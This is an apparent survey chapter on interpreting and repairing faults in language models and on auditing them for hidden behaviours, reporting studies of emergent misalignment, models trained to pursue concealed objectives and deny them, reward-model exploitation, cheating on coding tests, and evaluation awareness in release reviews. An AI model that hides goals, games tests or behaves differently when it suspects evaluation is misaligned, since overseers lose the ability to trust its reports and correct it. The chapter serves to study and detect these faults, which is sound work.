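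Prompts alone might not have led anyone to the provocative feature, because the two faults it drives look unrelated in the model's answers. When only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, the standard questions produced no misaligned answers, although the toxic persona feature's activation had already risen. A larger and more varied set of prompts might also have caught the problem, but the tester would have had to keep looking after seeing no misaligned answers.

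## Repairing a fault and checking the repair

An engineer who has found the features or layers behind a fault can delete the features, steer the model while it runs, edit the weights, or change the data or reward for further training. Ordinary fine-tuning on corrected examples doesn't require knowing which features or layers are responsible, and 120 examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment in the insecure-code model. An internal repair is therefore most likely to be worth the effort when corrected examples are scarce or expensive, or when fine-tuning hides a fault without removing it.

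### Removing features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, repaired a classifier that had learned to detect gender instead of profession. The linear classifier read the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to decide whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could score perfectly without learning anything about either job.

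The repair starts from the classifier, its training data and a set of sparse autoencoders. The researchers used attribution to find the 67 features that mattered most to the classifier's answers. They looked at the texts on which each feature was active and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. Some of these promoted female-associated language in women's biographies. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased data. This table gives results on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

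| Classifier | Profession correct (%) | Answer matches gender (%) | Profession correct in worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Features removed, then more training on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession that the classifier classified least accurately. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50 per cent of the time, so the repair removed nearly all of the dependence on gender.

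Training on balanced data did as well as feature removal on average and slightly better for the worst group, and it needs no autoencoders and no one to judge 67 features. An engineer who has balanced data should probably train on it. Feature removal is for cases where nobody has such data, for example because all the examples of one class came from a single source. Marks and colleagues compared feature removal with another method that needs no balanced labels, which classifies a text by its similarity to a list of named concepts. That method got 83.3 per cent of professions right, and 67.7 per cent in the worst group.

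The main risk is that deleting a feature also removes useful information. The further training raised accuracy from 88.5 to 93.1 per cent, which suggests that the deletion had this effect. Unwanted information can also remain in the part of the activations that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct, which was 1 to 15 per cent of the variance here. A person can inspect 67 features in an afternoon, but a fault in a large chat model may involve far more.

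### Steering while the model runs

Steering does not change a model's weights, so an engineer can switch it off at any time. Wang and colleagues had reduced emergent misalignment by subtracting features that training on bad advice had strengthened. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupre la Tour instead took the 1,000 features that the training had weakened most and added each of them back to the misaligned models.

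Several of these features restored good behaviour. Seven of the ten most effective were related to explanations, advice or answers in question-and-answer text. The most effective was the one that training had weakened most. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, whereas all the other effective features made the answers less coherent. In the original model, it was the most active feature on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and Dupre la Tour named it the "assistant persona" feature.

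Subtracting these features from the healthy model often did little to make it misaligned. Bad-advice training therefore seems to strengthen features that drive misalignment and weaken others that protect against it, and an engineer can act on either group.

Steering with the assistant persona feature works about as well as fine-tuning on good examples, and it needs no new training data. But it requires training an autoencoder first, then adding the vector at every token when the model runs. Dupre la Tour measured misalignment and incoherence but not skills such as mathematics or coding. GPT-5 was also used to compare answers steered in the two directions. It described those with the feature added as clear, neutral and practical, and those with it subtracted as creative and whimsical, so the repair might make a model's stories duller.

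Restoring a suppressed feature may not require steering. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) covers a related case in code generation, where 600 steps of harmful fine-tuning weakened many neurons that probes had linked to safety. The paper's defence trains only on the model's outputs and never targets those neurons, but many of them became more active again, and the model complied with far fewer harmful requests.

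### Editing weights

A weight edit is permanent and adds nothing to the cost of running the model. The best-known method is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to change single facts. It treats the second table of weights in an MLP as a lookup table. Let $W$ be that table and let $k$ be the vector that reaches it when the model reads about a subject, such as the Space Needle. The table returns $Wk$, and the engineer wants it to return a new vector $v^*$ that leads to a different answer. In simplified form, the edit is

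$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. The edit also changes the output for another subject with vector $k_2$, by the fraction $(k \cdot k_2)/(k \cdot k)$ of the same change. If that fraction is 0.3, the other subject receives an unintended 30 per cent of the edit. ROME reduces this spillover by taking account of the vectors that other subjects typically produce, but facts about similar subjects are still the obvious ones to check for damage.

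The engineer also has to choose which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues chose it with Causal Tracing, a form of patching. They add random noise to the subject's tokens, copy clean activations back into a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a group of layers raised it to 0.462, that would recover half of the loss. Restoring fairly early layers had the largest effect on average, so ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers.

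Finding where a model stores a fact may not help in choosing which layer to edit, although it seems like common sense that it would. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, comparing the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at that layer. The correlation was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. Edits worked well even at layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

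Those two percentages are slightly weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. Hase and colleagues found average success above 96 per cent at every layer they reported except the last, so most of the variation probably came from that layer, which left tracing little to explain. But they got similar results with other editing methods, measures of success and tasks, including erasing a fact. Across these tasks and methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others. If so, where a fact passes through the network is a separate question from where to intervene.

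In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirmed part of this objection. Fine-tuning only the components that Causal Tracing and similar methods picked out often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Their explanation is that these methods select components only by their effect on the final output, which favours components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Changing those components can leave the fact in the activations, where a differently worded question may still reach it.

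Guo and colleagues therefore looked for the layers that retrieve the fact. Using a dataset of 1,567 athletes, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to give 16 or 64 of the athletes a different sport. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these edits carried over to multiple-choice versions of the question better than the alternatives did. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true answers for half of the edited facts and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the retrieval layers relearned the true answers more slowly, or not at all.

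The objection still applies to Causal Tracing, and to edits meant only to change the answer to a particular prompt. Location seems to matter when the old information must be hard to recover, but the evidence is limited to simple facts and the method is laborious. Probes were suitable for athletes because there were only three sports to predict. For a more varied set of facts, the researchers had to trace the paths between components.

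### Changing the training data

Internal knowledge can also be useful before a fault exists. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used a direction associated with malicious behaviour to screen training examples. Their simplest method runs each example through the original model and takes the dot product of its activations $a$ with the direction $v$:

$$\text{score} = v \cdot a$$

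The engineer then drops the examples with the highest scores. Kowal and colleagues tried this on a public set of human-written conversations, of which about 2 to 3 per cent were toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on the whole set raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. It also raised the model's "evil" score, which a language model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100, from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent of examples that the filter ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8.

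That removes most of the harm with no measured loss of ability. However, there was little harm to remove, instruction-following was the only ability tested, and the dataset was evidently so repetitive that a twentieth of it was enough.

The filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds. Influence functions, an established method that uses gradients to estimate how each example changes a model's behaviour, took 1,161 seconds. The filter was less reliable when the harmful data did not resemble the harmful behaviour. For example, training on flawed solutions to school mathematics problems can make a model behave maliciously, but the filter sometimes failed completely to identify those solutions. A slower method that combines the direction with gradients was more robust. For this dataset, having a language model check the solutions might work better.

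Preference data allow a more direct comparison because each prompt has a chosen answer and a rejected one. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, measured which groups of autoencoder features were more active in the chosen answers of Dolci, a public dataset, than in the rejected ones. They predicted that training would strengthen these groups, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data. The predictions closely matched the actual changes, with an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. They were less accurate for particular kinds of prompt, with an $R^2$ of 0.58, probably because each kind often made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

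The comparison showed that some examples in Dolci reward a model for complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe on standard tests. *SAFER* (2025) applies a similar comparison inside a reward model, which is a network that scores answers during training. It uses the resulting features to clean safety data or to poison it.

### Changing the reward

Deleting examples can only stop a model from learning something. Changing the reward can also push it the other way. In this kind of training, the ideal final model produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

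$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. Small biases in the reward can therefore have large effects. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, but the reward is 0.5 higher for the one with more bold text. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal trained model would prefer that answer by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148.

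Bhalla and colleagues correct the reward with a score $s$ for the unwanted concept, which they read from a feature or a probe:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

If the bold answer scores 1, the plain one scores 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the bias disappears. Reversing the sign rewards a concept that the engineer wants more of. The researchers did this for refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It was the only method they tried that fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. The models also kept much of the accuracy they had gained from preference training.

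Other behaviours were harder to change. Correcting for one formatting habit, such as bold text, usually changed others, such as tables and emoji. Of four undesirable behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, only one, inventing web links in answers about sensitive subjects, fell by a statistically significant amount. Sycophancy barely changed, and very strong corrections reduced general accuracy instead. The model was already highly sycophantic before preference training, so the data contained little signal about sycophancy for the correction to use.

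The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which does not use the model's internals. During training, the prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, so the model has less reason to adopt it as a general habit. The engineer removes the request after training. This worked on traits that the researchers had planted in the data, including a habit of bringing up goblins, but it did not consistently improve refusals.

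Internal signals can also replace a reward that would be too expensive to compute. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce false claims in long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. They estimated that using Gemini 2.5 Pro to check corrections against the web would cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. Instead, they used Gemini to label a sample, trained small probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels, and computed the rewards from the probes' outputs for about $3,800.

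One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and training reinforces the ones with high scores. The model could learn to produce activations that fool the probes, so the researchers computed the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model. Training can change that copy's activations only by changing the text it is given.

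The headline figure of 58 per cent fewer hallucinations is for the whole system, which generates 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and inserts the best into the answer as Gemma writes it. The trained model on its own produced only 10 per cent fewer. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, produced around 31 per cent fewer. An engineer could therefore get about half the benefit without changing the model's weights.

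Gemma lost little general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by no more than one point. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 256 corrections, the chosen correction succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than when they used grades that Gemma itself gave in words. It is still unknown whether Gemini's more expensive rewards would have trained a better model.

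### What a regression test must cover

After any of these repairs, the engineer needs a regression test, which is a fixed set of checks to run before and after a change. Hase and colleagues use three scores that suit an edited fact. In this invented example, an engineer has edited a model that used to output Sydney as the capital of Australia.

| Check | Prompt | Probability of "Canberra" before | After | Score |
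|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault | "The capital of Australia is" | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| A paraphrase | "Australia is governed from the city of" | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| A neighbouring fact | "The capital of New Zealand is" | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

For the fault and the paraphrase, the score is the improvement divided by the largest possible improvement, so the fault scores (0.92 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.90. For the neighbouring fact, where nothing should change, the score is 1 minus the ratio of the change to the largest possible change. The edit succeeds on the original prompt but mostly fails on the paraphrase, so it has corrected the model's answer to one wording without repairing the underlying fault. The engineer should also check the raw probabilities, because the neighbouring fact scores well even though the model is now eleven times as likely to call Canberra the capital of New Zealand.

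Paraphrases should include different formats, such as the multiple-choice questions that Guo and colleagues used, and other languages if the model's users speak them. If the repair is meant to remove dangerous knowledge, the engineer should also try to bring it back with further training. Ordinary safety fine-tuning can do badly on this test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an argument that such fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. In one study it covers, models whose developers had filtered the pretraining data still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps of training on biological-threat material. However, filtering pretraining data is expensive and can't repair a model that has already been trained.

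General benchmarks such as MMLU can detect broad damage but may miss a repair that improves its target score in a trivial way. For example, a model can make fewer false claims by making fewer claims overall, or refuse more harmful requests by refusing everything. Prasad and colleagues checked for the first problem and found that the model averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before. Bhalla and colleagues checked for the second by testing harmless requests, including some that only sound dangerous. Long outputs also need checking, because repeated or severe corrections occasionally made Gemma's text incoherent.

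Finally, the judge of a repair should not have helped make it. Gemini supplied the labels for Prasad and colleagues' probes and also graded the final results, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could have entered the reward and then been counted as a success. The researchers reduced this risk by auditing some of the labels by hand. An engineer who repairs a model with probes should do the same or use a different grader for the final test.

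## Searching a model for faults nobody has seen

Tracing or repairing a fault starts from an example of it, but an auditor looking for unknown faults has no example to start from. If the search finds nothing, that result is only as convincing as the auditor's record at finding planted faults. Researchers establish that record with an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and other people or agents try to identify it without being told what it is. Their success rate measures how well their methods work, at least for behaviours like the planted one.

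### One planted objective and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which a model's hidden behaviour involved the reward models that score answers during training. The organisers made up 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a recipe a higher score if it contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these mistakes were real, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it not to admit why it did so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits.

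Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. In conversation it showed odd habits, such as putting chocolate in a sushi recipe, that had no obvious connection to each other. Three teams correctly traced the habits to errors in reward models. All three could search the model's training data, and they found the small set of documents that described the errors. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

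The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active sparse autoencoder features until it found one most active on the documents about reward-model errors. An ordinary search of the training data for text close in meaning to the same sentence found the documents equally well, so the result was weaker evidence than it first seemed that the team had extracted a secret from the model.

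The autoencoder did better when an auditor started from a symptom, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for text similar to that recipe returned only recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote it were for reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Anthropic still concluded that the work did not settle whether interpretability is valuable in practical audits, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

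People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an agent from a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data and inspect its features. A single agent solved the same game in 13 per cent of runs, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When another program ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Much of that gain could come from more attempts. If four agents each had an independent 13 per cent chance, at least one would succeed $1 - 0.87^4$ = 43 per cent of the time, though the program would still have to pick out the right answer. Anthropic had also developed the agents on this game, so both figures may overstate how well they would do on others.

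### Turning activations into sentences

A sparse autoencoder gives an auditor a list of labelled features to sort through. Two newer kinds of activation-reading tool produce ordinary sentences instead.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt that contains a few placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" While the oracle processes the prompt, they add one activation to its own vector at each placeholder:

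$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's vector at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the activation under study. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$. For example, if $h_i$ has length 10 and $v_i$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, the formula adds (6, 8) to $h_i$. Activations from different layers can differ a lot in size, and rescaling removes that difference.

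The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples for which the text itself supplied the right answer. Some asked about instructions in the model's prompt, some were yes-or-no classifications, and some asked for the words just before or after the activations. They then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models, which the training had not included. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. On models that followed secret instructions, the oracles scored 59 per cent and the best earlier white-box tool 52 per cent. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret tested.

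An oracle will usually give an answer even when it has little evidence, because it isn't trained to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest an answer. An auditor who asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian may get a plausible "yes" that isn't based on the activation.

The natural-language autoencoder removes the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The other, the reconstructor $R$, has to recover the activation from the text alone. Training makes the average error small:

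$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)$$

The researchers report how much better this is than always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2\right]}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on text summaries that Claude wrote, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. This stage doesn't require anyone to supply correct descriptions, so any text can serve as training material.

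A description can be false even when the error is low, because the two copies could develop a private code that a reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French, and the scores dropped only slightly. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly, such pairs consistently came to rely on false wording to reconstruct the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related result by Chalnev, who had independently built a similar tool. The tool's descriptions were distinctive enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

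The descriptions also contain errors. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. In their tests, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the rate rose, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would do. Chen's alternative training method, which models the whole range of activations that fit a description, slowed this rise.

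Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had an agent replay the reward-model game without access to the training data, the condition under which the human team had failed. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new tool and less than 3 per cent without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions across the answer, and found some that mentioned known biases of reward models.

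This is probably the clearest case of an internal tool finding something an auditor could not otherwise have found. However, the researchers trained the tool at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Tools trained at a later layer revealed individual habits but not their connection to reward models, and an auditor looking for an unfamiliar fault would not know which layer to choose. When the agent could search the pretraining documents, text search alone did well and the new tool added nothing.

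### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing tools on a single planted objective gives little evidence about which ones work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for *AuditBench*. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

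The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target in all 13 tool configurations, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. It ended each investigation by submitting ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them to be right. With 16 runs for each model and configuration, the benchmark covers 11,648 investigations.

The most successful tools were black-box. One makes the target continue raw text outside the chat format, another makes it write the user's next message, and a third, prefilling, makes it begin its reply with chosen words. These tools did no better than chat on their own, but they became useful in "scaffolded" versions, where a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results.

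| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

(When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they gave about 37 per cent for chat alone and over 50 per cent for the best tools. The table has the figures from the current paper.)

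The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into likely next words. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. With the weaker training against confession, the tools raised average success from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent on models trained with documents, but barely changed it on models trained with conversations. With the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone on both kinds of model.

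Internal tools made some behaviours much easier to find. One type of model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. Activation oracles found this behaviour in 88 per cent of runs, compared with 0 per cent for chat alone, according to the announcement. The current paper gives 14 of 16 runs for the oracles and 1 of 16 for chat. Sparse autoencoders succeeded in 8 of 16, because features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. However, two of the scaffolded black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16, so an auditor could find this behaviour without the activations.

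None of the white-box tools helped the agent find the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With the scaffolded user-message tool, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it often produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

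### Good evidence and wrong answers

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using an agent, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that passed often failed to raise the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Agents often underused the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When agents could prefill the target's response, they often started it with words the target would probably have used anyway, which reveals nothing new.

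Some tools also drew agents away from better leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those faults. Summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in many simulated scenarios, had a similar effect. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri.

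Agents sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis even when they had the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding. They made the same kind of mistake with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

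These results therefore depend on the agent as well as the tool. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent might learn more from the same feature list. It might also need the scaffolding less, which would improve results with the plain black-box tools too.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

All of these games use models that someone deliberately altered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead collected odd behaviours that ordinary models already had. Their method, published in August 2026, is called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

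1. Sample. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Screen. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour in any single response.
3. Investigate. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour has changed.
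4. Verify. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, max, rounds down, and adds its second parameter, min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of error. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Nothing else in the code had changed, so the misleading names seem to have caused the error.

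Karvonen, Ong and colleagues use the measured outcomes as the correct answers, not the agent's explanations, because many of those are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. An item counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by no more than 15. The researchers discard anything in between. The false items are hard to dismiss because the investigating agent had thought each edit worth trying.

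A predictor model then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some conditions it can also call one activation-reading tool up to five times. This table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

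| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The researchers found no improvement on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more calls or more tokens per call did not help, nor did an automated overnight search for better prompts and settings.

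The tools did affect the predictors' estimates. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. A predictor was judging the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt required replies in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that can write from models that can't, and the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

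In another case, the predictor answered correctly from the transcript alone but incorrectly when it also had the tool's descriptions. Gemma had filled in a streaming channel, "xqc", that the user never mentioned, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

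The natural-language autoencoder made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. The predictor's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that had no effect and fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that did.

### Naming a topic and stating a cause

The tools that did well on planted secrets were no help here, most likely because the relevant information was already visible in the prompt. A planted secret shows up in the activations as a topic that is out of place. If a model is hiding the word "moon", an auditor can look for concepts that are active as the assistant's reply begins but appear nowhere in the conversation. Minder and colleagues could identify the theme of narrow fine-tuning for much the same reason. But Gemma's error about the random number came from the words "max" and "min" in the prompt.

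*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes a similar point formally. Under its definition, a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only when the relevant information is in the activations and not in the input. Secrets from fine-tuning are that kind of information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hide a different word, and applied a verbaliser trained on the original model. The verbaliser gave three different answers, so it could not have been just restating the text. An auditor may not need a new tool for each copy. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reused such tools on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models, and reconstruction became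 noticeably worse only for the largest model.

The two kinds of test also involve different tasks. To find a secret word, an auditor only has to name it. On AuditBench, a topic such as AI regulation was enough for the agent to ask the right questions and use the model's answers to confirm the rest. A CHIVE predictor can't ask the model anything and has to decide whether one thing causes another. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues checked 479 claims for which the edit did change the behaviour, and found that the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only three of them, or 0.6 per cent. Weaker hints were common, but they also appeared for many edits that had no effect, and adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by only 0.001.

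Karvonen, Ong and colleagues question whether these tools are useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses to test by other means, as supporters could argue. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60 per cent of attempts. This suggests that when someone has already noticed a behaviour, possible explanations are easy to find and choosing between them is harder. But the test covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. The result also doesn't apply to searching for a fault that has not yet shown itself, because there is no behaviour to describe.

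The researchers give several reasons why their test may understate the tools' usefulness. Most of the behaviours tested are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Those that developers investigate before releasing a model can be more sophisticated, such as writing code to fool a grader, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think these may have clearer representations inside the model. Investigators also tend to rely on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may carry more information than the average output in the test. The rules excluded steering and patching because changing the activations comes close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to predict. The causal relationship might also be in the weights or circuits, which none of the three tools examines.

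Reviewers often want to know what a model believed rather than what would have happened under a different prompt, but claims about belief usually matter because of a causal claim behind them. If a tool indicates that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction, this is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have left the restriction alone. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on tool output are only "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests like this one. Three of the researchers work at Anthropic, which uses these tools in its own reviews. They would prefer investigators to edit the prompt or the activations and see what happens. A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, so expense doesn't rule this out for most behaviours. A clean edit is much harder to design for something like a model's unspoken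 suspicion that it is being tested, and an auditor may then have to rely on the activations alone.

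## Use in release reviews and incident investigations

When Anthropic reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5 for release in 2025, it had to deal with the problem that a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. Many of the tests were honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in them but often wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about behaviour with real users. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness."

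### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers usually publish a report called a system card with each new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers looked for internal signs of evaluation awareness. They first compared the activations of sparse autoencoder features in an early training snapshot and the final model. On the tests for misalignment, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had grown most. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so these features could not simply have reflected the model's remarks about a test. Feature activations barely changed on ordinary documents. Some features for harmful AI personas had also become less active on the honeypots, which Anthropic takes as a sign of real improvement.

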